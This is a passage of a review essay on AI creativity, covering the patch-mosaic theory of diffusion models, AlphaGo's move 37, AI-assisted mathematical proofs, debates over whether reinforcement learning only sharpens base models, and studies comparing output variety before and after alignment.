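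They then worked out the best score a network could learn under these limits. Equivariance alone adds little, since the network could produce only shifted copies of training pictures. Locality alone adds much more, because patches far apart can move towards different training pictures, although each patch still moves towards a training patch from the same position. With both limits, a patch can move towards a patch from any position in any training picture.

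The formula for the combined case is like the one above but compares patches instead of whole pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call it the equivariant local score machine. It needs no training and works directly from the training pictures. If the process settles, every pixel has the same value as the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model that learned the ideal score could produce only those two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, and edges that wrap round, the machine can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. It can therefore produce stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three do.

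Vertical stripes alone allow many new pictures. On a grid 8 pixels wide, 44 striped patterns pass the test, and on a grid 16 pixels wide, 2,204 do. None of them is in the training set, although every pixel follows a training patch.

### How well the theory predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They used two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net. A pixel's update can depend on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels in the ResNet and on the whole picture in the U-Net. The training sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA).

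The table gives the median r² (1 is a perfect match) over 100 starting noises. The last column shows how well the ideal score, which only copies training pictures, predicts the same outputs.

| Training pictures | Network | Patch theory | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
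| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The version with locality alone was the best predictor for the U-Net trained on faces. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same places in every CelebA picture, so a pixel's position is useful, and a U-Net can determine that position from the picture's borders.

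The theory also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes draw trousers with three legs, and the formula produces them too. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the extra fingers in early AI pictures gave Kamb the idea for the theory because they resembled the errors of a developing embryo, in which cells respond to their neighbours without a plan of the whole body.

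To make these predictions, Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the right patch size in the networks they were predicting, because they had no way to calculate it in advance. The size shrinks during generation, from large patches at the start to 3 × 3 at the end.

The match is clearly weaker for the network with attention, a mechanism that lets any part of a picture influence any other. Many of its pictures look like the predicted mosaic reworked into an object, with a sharper foreground and a smoother background. Others are coherent pictures that hardly resemble the prediction. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. They predicted that attention would make local features consistent across the whole picture, and confirmed this on a dataset built for the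 purpose. The extended theory is still far from covering the large generators people use, and language models have neither locality nor equivariance built in. The physicist Giulio Biroli told Quanta Magazine that the theory is very important but "not the whole story".

### Does the novelty come from the network or the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, accept that locality matters but dispute its origin. They conclude that networks learn which pixels to use from the correlations in their training pictures. They found similar local patterns in a diffusion transformer, whose attention layers span the whole picture. They also added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR10 picture and trained a U-Net on them. The network's estimates for a pixel then depended on pixels all along the W, including distant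 ones.

Lukoianov and colleagues also calculated the relevant areas from those correlations, without measuring a trained network. Their formula reached an r² of 0.59 on CIFAR10, compared with 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's, and 0.90 on a set of centred faces, compared with 0.80. The two groups used different networks and possibly different versions of r², so the low score for Kamb and Ganguli's formula on CIFAR10 isn't necessarily a failed replication. Lukoianov and colleagues' version of r² can be negative, and it gave the copying baseline −0.55 on CIFAR10, where Kamb and Ganguli had reported about 0.4. The ranking of the two formulas on the same test is therefore more informative than the gap between papers. On CIFAR10, both formulas scored well below a second network trained from a different random start, which reached 0.85, so both leave out much of what such networks learn.

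The network's design matters as well as the data. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture in three steps before enlarging it again, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with four shrinking steps mostly reproduced training pictures, and one with two produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which carry information through the network, made the faces blurry even though the area of the picture used to compute each pixel stayed the same. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its design suit the data.

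The patch theory also works for models that don't use ordinary noise. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose each pixel from a short list of values and corrupt pictures by replacing values at random. They derived a similar formula, which compares patches by counting the pixels that differ. For CIFAR10 with eight possible values, the formula's most likely value for a pixel matched the trained network's 92% of the time with patches 3 pixels wide and 82% of the time with patches 7 pixels wide.

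Larger patches are harder because the training set covers such a small fraction of them. If each pixel can take eight values, there are about 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches and about 10<sup>44</sup> possible 7 × 7 patches, but the 5,000 training pictures contain only roughly 5 million patches. The network therefore has to extrapolate for most 7 × 7 patches, and the formula no longer describes that extrapolation well.

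The theory works less well for a variant that hides pixels instead of randomising them. In this case, the exact formula uses only training patches that match every visible pixel, so it gives no answer when there are none, although real networks still do. Bechara and colleagues could imitate those networks only by loosening the match with a number fitted to each one.

### Are the mosaics creative?

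On the product view, pictures must be both new and good to count as creative. The copying objection is roughly right about patches a few pixels wide, but the whole pictures are new. If rearranging patches is only blending, then so is writing a poem with familiar words.

The case that these pictures have value is weaker. The formula includes no test of whether a picture is good, and it produces three-legged trousers by the same process as ordinary ones. Kamb and Ganguli measured how predictable the pictures were but did not ask anyone to rate them. Levine and Weiss's faces were also new, but they were distorted. Much of the value came from the people who took the original photographs and chose network designs that tend to give realistic results.

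The results support Langland-Hassan's claim that a tuned network's outputs are not accidents, since a formula can predict many of them closely. But they weaken his reply to the copying objection. The patch formula keeps every training picture and recombines the pieces, and its results closely match those of networks that keep no pictures. A system can therefore produce what amounts to a collage of its training pictures without storing them. Langland-Hassan can accept this, because he also argues that derivative work can be creative, and gives Bob Dylan's debt to Woody Guthrie as an example. He would find it harder to explain why the untrained formula should count as less creative than the network if the two make nearly the same pictures.

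Anyone who thinks creativity requires intention can accept all these findings and still deny that the networks are creative. Patches adjusting to match their neighbours are much like the snowflakes and dunes that Stokes and Paul compared with image generators. But the theory does not prove that the networks lack intentions. Few people would conclude that a painter had no intentions just because a complete account of the neurons in the painter's brain did not mention any.

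A model can lose originality without any alignment, which matters for the dispute about whether alignment reduces creativity. Nobody had tuned Levine and Weiss's networks to human preferences or trained them to be safe, yet one extra shrinking step was enough to make them copy training faces instead of generating new ones.

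## A Go move and new mathematical proofs: discovery by models trained towards a goal

Training can also take a system beyond its examples. In the clearest cases, systems trained to win at Go or reach correct answers in mathematics found a move and proofs that nobody had found before. If creativity means valuable historical novelty, these cases are evidence against the claim that post-training destroys it.

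### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side, where hardly any expert would have played.

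*AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of the system, describes two neural networks. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, and the value network predicts the winner from a given position. The policy network first learned from thousands of expert games, much as a base model learns from text. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against different versions of itself, and reinforcement learning favoured play that led to wins.

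During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. At each step it explored the move $a$ with the highest total:

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average estimated result of the continuations AlphaGo has tried after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is the same for every move at that step. A move with a probability of 20% that the search has tried 1,999 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search therefore starts with the moves an expert would consider and reaches unlikely ones later.

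AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high expected result for AlphaGo to choose it despite such a low probability. Improbable moves are not necessarily good, since most moves that experts avoid are bad. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was just as improbable by AlphaGo's estimate, and it helped him win.

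Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, at first found move 37 odd. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes his reaction from Wired: "It's not a human move." He then kept calling it beautiful. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

These reactions come close to meeting a test that Boden proposed in 1998, which Langland-Hassan quotes. Boden wrote that the "ultimate vindication" of creative AI would be a program whose new ideas perplexed or repelled people at first, but which could persuade them that the ideas were valuable. AlphaGo persuaded people by winning, without giving an argument. Langland-Hassan also cites a study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human play improved and became more varied after programs like AlphaGo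 appeared.

The music producer Rick Rubin, whom Langland-Hassan also quotes, credits the move to a machine that learned the game without human lessons. That describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero. The AlphaGo that played Lee began by imitating experts, so it is a closer parallel to today's language models, which also imitate people before developers train them towards a goal.

### A fluid that breaks down

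The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that such a flow does not always stay smooth. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, while its energy stays finite throughout. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it the most important proof by an AI model up to then "by a significant margin".

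OpenAI staff chose the problem and steered the search, while AI agents worked out the proof. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used a coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion tokens.

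Another pair, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used several language models to prove that the Euler equations also break down under a smooth force. The mathematician Tao (2026) described their work on the day of OpenAI's announcement and traced the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had made it work only with a rougher force. The approach builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow then amplify.

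OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge and Buckmaster. Buckmaster objected that almost nobody else was pursuing the version with an outside force, and that a model given only the problem would not settle on it within days. The official problem includes versions with a force, though, and OpenAI says it had assigned them to separate groups. This partly answers the objection, because it explains the choice of version but not of method. On the method, OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

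OpenAI also says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Nobody had proved the theorem before, so it is historically new however the dispute ends. The dispute bears on how much of the method was new and who deserves credit for it.

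### A conjecture about quantum computers

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input. Quantum computers can answer some questions with exponentially fewer looks than ordinary computers need, but the best-known examples require the input to have a rare pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether an exponential advantage is also possible for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. They reduced this question to a statement about polynomials whose inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1.

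The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with a polynomial on four bits:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit has an influence of 0.01. The first and second bits each matter only when the other is 1, so each has an influence of 0.02. The conjecture says that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of the polynomial and $d$ is its degree.

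This connects to quantum computing because after $T$ looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. The ordinary computer reads an influential bit, then does the same with the polynomial that remains, until that polynomial is nearly constant. If an influential bit always exists, this takes few looks on most inputs.

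In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, announced that it had proved the conjecture with its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. PSI acknowledges earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, by David Reimer and by others. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years, but he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model.

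Accounts of who made the discovery differ even without a dispute. PSI credits the system with finding the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that David Turturean of PSI discovered it using the system. Someone who thinks only agents can be creative would prefer the second description, which presents the model as an instrument.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

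Boden links her three kinds of surprise to three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within a conceptual space, the range of possibilities that a style or set of rules allows. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so people can have ideas that were previously impossible.

In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins gave this a more formal description. It starts with a universe $U$ of all possible items and a set of rules $R$, which pick out the conceptual space:

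$$C = \{x \in U : x \text{ satisfies } R\}$$

A separate set of rules, $T$, describes how a creator gets from known items to new ones, and a third set, $E$, describes how to evaluate them. Exploring means using $T$ to find new items in $C$ that score well under $E$. Transforming means changing $R$ or $T$. Wiggins treats this as exploration at a higher level, in a space of possible rules.

| Part of the framework | AlphaGo | Agents looking for proofs |
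|---|---|---|
| Universe $U$ | any sequence of moves | any mathematical text |
| Rules $R$ | the rules of Go, or the habits of expert play | the standards of valid proof, or a field's accepted methods |
| Search $T$ | policy network and tree search | language models, messages and human steering |
| Evaluation $E$ | predicted winner | the agents' own checks, and Lean |

Whether Move 37 was exploratory or transformational depends on the choice of $R$. If $R$ is the rules of Go, the move was exploratory, because it was legal. If $R$ is the habits of expert play, the move broke them, and Google DeepMind's claim that it "upended centuries of traditional wisdom" would make it transformational. Wiggins's separation of $R$ from $T$ gives a more precise answer. AlphaGo kept the rules and the aim of the game but searched differently from human players, who then changed their own search.

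If $R$ is the standards of valid proof, every new proof in mathematics is exploratory, including those that founded whole fields. It is more useful to define $R$ as a field's accepted methods, and mathematicians' comments then mostly suggest combination and exploration. Blanc and colleagues told PSI that its proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and joins them "in a rather magical way". In their exposition, they compare one step with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang and another with a lemma of Reimer's.

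In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force. Their strategy was to construct an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as "one of the expected paths".

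A better candidate for transformation is a result about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two $n$ by $n$ tables grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and many experts were confident that $\omega$ was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is more shocked that AI could prove $\omega$ to be above 2 at all, because he had expected that to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. But his surprise is about what the AI proved, and the proof might still rest on familiar tools used better than anyone had thought possible.

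Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that month with an internal AI model, but no one yet knows which of Boden's three kinds of creativity the proof shows. Tao describes an enormous proof that exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that a proof is correct. First impressions are that it draws on the full power of existing theory, but mathematicians still have to extract its strategy.

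Franceschelli and Musolesi, writing before these proofs, argue that language-model agents combine and explore but do not transform. They say agents can derive theorems from established premises but cannot invent new premises, as the creators of non-Euclidean geometry did. An agent chooses each action by sampling from a model of human language, so they argue that it stays within what humans have already conceived. The one exception they allow is that fine-tuning might push a model away from the human pattern. Self-play did this to AlphaGo. On their argument, post-training could therefore lead to transformational creativity.

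They have stronger doubts about models choosing problems. They quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. People posed all the problems described here, most of them decades ago.

The value of a correct proof can also be disputed. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in physics, since engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians mainly wanted the ideas they would develop while solving the problem. If the value lies in those ideas, checking the proof in Lean measures only part of it.

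### What the discoveries imply about post-training

AlphaGo shows that training towards a goal can take a system from imitating to producing something new and valuable. The proofs are less direct evidence, because OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company trained its model, and Anthropic's model is not public. Still, systems that follow instructions, run code and work on one problem for days are very different from base models, which only continue a text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the key driver of such reasoning models.

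Post-training therefore does not in itself eliminate historical creativity. It might still reduce it, but nobody tested this by giving a base model the same problems and computing power. The proofs also provide little evidence about safety training, because they reflect the combined effect of everything the developers did.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the discoveries come from the base model, because reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have given.

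Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a tuned model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the scores are 2% and 60%. The base model overtakes the tuned model at the 46th attempt and reaches 87% by the 100th, while the tuned model stays at 60%. The tuned model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

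Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. The tuned models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led its tuned version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

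Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the working for the 25 hardest problems that a base model had solved in one test set, each in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The tuned models' lower randomness does not fully explain why they solve fewer problems over many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised a tuned model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

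They conclude that the tuned models' reasoning was already within the base models' range. Part of the evidence is that base models assigned high probability to solutions written by tuned models, though this test covered only two problems. Karouzos and colleagues' result on school arithmetic fits this conclusion, since their base model nearly always found the right answer within sixteen attempts.

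Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion with different training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that after more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved some kinds of problem that its starting version had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier tasks to harder ones, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, and they suggested that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could help models find new reasoning.

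The same experiments also included a form of post-training that adds abilities. A model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. So even if reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, it doesn't follow that all post-training does.

The distinction between sharpening and discovering also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed less than once in 10<sup>45</sup> attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed in 37% of attempts. Sharpening at every step can therefore turn a practically impossible proof into a feasible one, although the example exaggerates the gap because real agents can notice mistakes and go back. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that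 even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so a base model's range is only meaningful for a realistic number of attempts.

Move 37 shows another limit of pass@k. A player who imitated human experts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move on each try, and a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 10,000 tries. By this measure, the move was already within the imitator's range. A player who placed stones at random would choose it more often, since only about 325 points were free. Neither player would know that the move was good. AlphaGo's achievement was to pick it out, which it could do because of its training and search.

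Lean can do this final selection for proofs, but no such checker exists for poems or stories. With Lean, a base model that finds one correct proof in a million attempts would still be useful to anyone with enough compute to generate that many.

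## Variety with and without a test of quality: studies that reach opposite verdicts

No program can reject bad stories the way Lean rejects invalid proofs, so anyone who measures the variety of a model's output must decide whether to count the bad outputs. Researchers who count every output usually find that alignment makes models less creative, while those who count only the good ones often find the opposite, sometimes for the same models.

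### Three experiments on Llama 2

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) defines creativity as variety of wording and meaning, and does not require the outputs to be good. It compares two 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base model and the chat model that Meta made from it, both at a temperature of 1. The models are old now, but the paper is still one of the clearest statements of the case that alignment reduces creativity.

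In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers were aged from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types in the Myers–Briggs personality test. The chat model's customers were almost all women aged 28 to 35. They were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, and had only six of the personality types. Nearly all of them loved the coffee machine, while some of the base model's customers complained about it.

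In the second experiment, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was", about the computing pioneer, 200 times. When Mohammadi plotted the continuations by meaning, the chat model's formed four clusters and the base model's were scattered. The average similarity between continuations was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model, but this score compares words, so it is weaker evidence about ideas than the plot.

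Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's biographies and changed its second sentence to begin "She was not". The model generated a few improbable tokens to accommodate the change, then returned to one of its usual accounts. Mohammadi compares these accounts to attractor states, which a physical system returns to after a small push. The base model showed nothing similar even at low temperatures, so Mohammadi concludes that alignment does more than make a model less random. Mohammadi supports this with examples but does not count how often it happens.

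The third experiment measured how certain each model was about its next token. Both models continued a sentence about Steve, the head of a start-up, 100 times. At each step Mohammadi took the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and calculated their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If each of the five has a probability of 20%, the entropy is 2.32 bits, the highest possible value. If one has 90% and the others 2.5% each, the entropy is 0.67 bits. The average entropy was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 bits for the chat model.

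Mohammadi's conclusion that the chat model is "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs" does not follow from its low entropy. A model could choose at random among a thousand plots in its first few words and then write each story with complete certainty. Its average entropy per token would be close to zero, but its stories would differ greatly.

Mohammadi's explanation for the loss is more convincing. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the language model gains nothing by giving different answers to different users. Developers limit the resulting repetition by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of an answer, $R(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is a model with probabilities

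$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Meta set $\beta$ at 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 models. At that setting, if one answer's reward were only 0.05 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's would grow by a factor of about 148. Real training stops well short of this result, but the formula shows why small differences in reward can greatly change how often an answer appears.

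Some of the base model's variety came from factual errors, which raise its score when only variety is measured. Mohammadi describes the statements about Hopper as factually correct, but one of the base model's samples says that she graduated from the "University of New York", which does not exist, and took a master's degree at Columbia. She studied at Vassar and Yale. The chat model made mistakes too, and once gave her birthday as 9 November instead of 9 December.

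### Counting only what works

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety without quality has little practical value, since random tokens are as varied as text can be. They propose a measure called effective semantic diversity. For $K$ outputs from the same prompt, it is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid outputs}}{K}$$

They tested it first on programs, because a computer can check a program's validity and meaning without a human or AI judge. They took 108 tasks from programming competitions and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. In one task, for example, the program receives sets of four real numbers and can do anything with them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs for every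 test input.

Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are valid and all 10 do different things. It scores 0.10. A tuned model also writes 100 programs, of which 90 are valid, and these do 30 different things. It scores 0.30. The tuned model has given the user three times as many different valid programs, but two thirds of its valid programs are repeats, while none of the base model's are. Whether tuning increased or reduced variety therefore depends on whether we count the different valid programs or measure how often valid programs repeat.

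The share of repeats exaggerates the difference, because repeats become more common as a sample grows. If the tuned model's 30 kinds of program were equally likely, its first ten valid programs would include eight or nine kinds. Shypula and colleagues noticed this problem, so when they compared only valid programs, they used the share of pairs that differ, which depends much less on sample size. In the example, 100% of the base model's pairs of valid programs differ, compared with 98% of the tuned model's.

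If the tuned model can produce only 30 kinds of program, the base model could overtake it given enough samples, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Shypula and colleagues always took 32 samples and suggest studying whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

Their results reproduce both verdicts. The table compares each kind of post-training with the base model using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 or below −0.8 conventionally count as large. Raw variety is the average difference in meaning between outputs, whatever their quality.

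| Training after the base model | Programs: effective variety | Programs: raw variety | Stories: effective variety | Stories: raw variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | +1.36 | −0.42 | +1.66 | −2.61 |
| Up to direct preference optimisation | +1.10 | −2.37 | +0.89 | −4.27 |
| Up to reinforcement learning | +1.54 | −2.12 | +3.91 | −5.68 |

The raw columns match Mohammadi's result, and the effective columns show the opposite. Shypula and colleagues also compared the valid programs written by preference-tuned models with those written by models trained by imitation alone. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive, but there were so many more of them that these models' effective variety was still higher.

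### A slip in the pairwise formula

Shypula and colleagues define the difference between two programs as 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and have the same meaning, and 1 otherwise. A pair with one valid and one invalid program therefore scores 1. If a model writes five identical valid programs and five invalid ones, 25 of the 45 pairs are mixed, so the model scores 25/45, or 0.56, although it produced only one distinct working program. The original formula would give it 0.10.

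Shypula and colleagues say they use the original formula for most experiments. They use the pairwise version only for valid programs, where no mixed pairs exist. An appendix also restates the rule so that any pair with an invalid output scores 0. The printed definition therefore looks like a slip that did not affect the main results.

One set of figures in the appendix leaves some doubt. It gives the base version of Llama 2 7B a score of 10.2% for effective variety in programs, although only 6.7% of its programs were valid. The original formula cannot produce this score, because distinct valid programs cannot outnumber valid programs, but counting mixed pairs could. That error would raise the tuned models' scores more, since mixed pairs are most common when half the programs are valid, and the tuned models came closer to half. But the same figures also contradict the paper's summary on the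 variety of program structure, so some columns may be mislabeled.

### Why the result for stories is weaker

No computer can run a story to see whether it works. For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues asked an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the quality $V$ of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

$$d(g,h) = V(g)\,V(h)\,\bigl(1-\text{Sim}(g,h)\bigr)$$

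They tested Meta's own chat models and also Tülu, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI makes by post-training Meta's base models with published recipes. The Tülu 3 models that count as reinforcement learning had already learned from ranked answers and then practised on checkable tasks, so their scores reflect both. These are some of the scores, in percent, for prompts without examples:

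| Model | Quality | Raw variety | Effective variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 19.7 | 77.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | 22.4 | 67.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruct version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, imitation only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, up to preference tuning | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, up to reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 24.2 | 17.8 |

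Mohammadi compared the same two Llama 2 models, which score almost the same here. With two examples in the prompt, the chat version scored lower, at 2.4 against 3.4. Shypula and colleagues tested four of Meta's base models with three styles of prompt, and the base model beat Meta's own tuned version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The benefit for stories therefore comes from Tülu, not from post-training in general. The judge gave the stories from Meta's tuned models surprisingly low marks for finished assistants, which may reflect the prompts more than the models' writing.

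The effect of preference tuning is also unclear from the Tülu scores. According to the paper's summary, models trained up to reinforcement learning had much more effective variety in stories than models trained by imitation alone, but the individual scores do not show this. Across both sizes of Tülu 3 and all three prompts, the average was 19.4 after imitation and 18.5 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain over the base model came with imitation.

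The formula also counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair. This is reasonable, because a pair of different stories is useful only if both are worth reading. But the choice largely decides the result. With quality counted twice, Tülu 3.1 scores nearly twice as high as the Llama 3.1 base model it came from. If we multiply each model's average variety by its average quality only once, both score about 22%.

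### Comparing outputs with existing text

All these experiments compare a model's outputs with each other. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measure originality instead, by working out how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. They search 900 million web documents for every sequence of words in the text. The uniqueness of the text at length $n$ is the share of its words that do not belong to any matching sequence of $n$ or more words. Adding up the uniqueness at each length gives the Creativity Index:

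$$\text{Creativity Index} = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(n)$$

Suppose the longest string of words in a ten-word sentence that also appears on the web is six words long. The sentence's uniqueness is 0.4 at lengths five and six and 1 at length seven, for a total of 1.8. A sentence with no matches would score 3 over the same range.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo continue novels from an opening sentence, before and after post-training. The index fell by an average of 30.1%, but by only 8.9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so most of the loss was in exact wording. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models had adopted phrases that people like.

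The index doesn't test quality, so a random string of words would get the highest possible score. Classic novels scored 21.6% higher than popular fiction for young adults. The difference could reflect literary merit, or just old-fashioned vocabulary, which would be rare on the modern web whether or not the book was any good.

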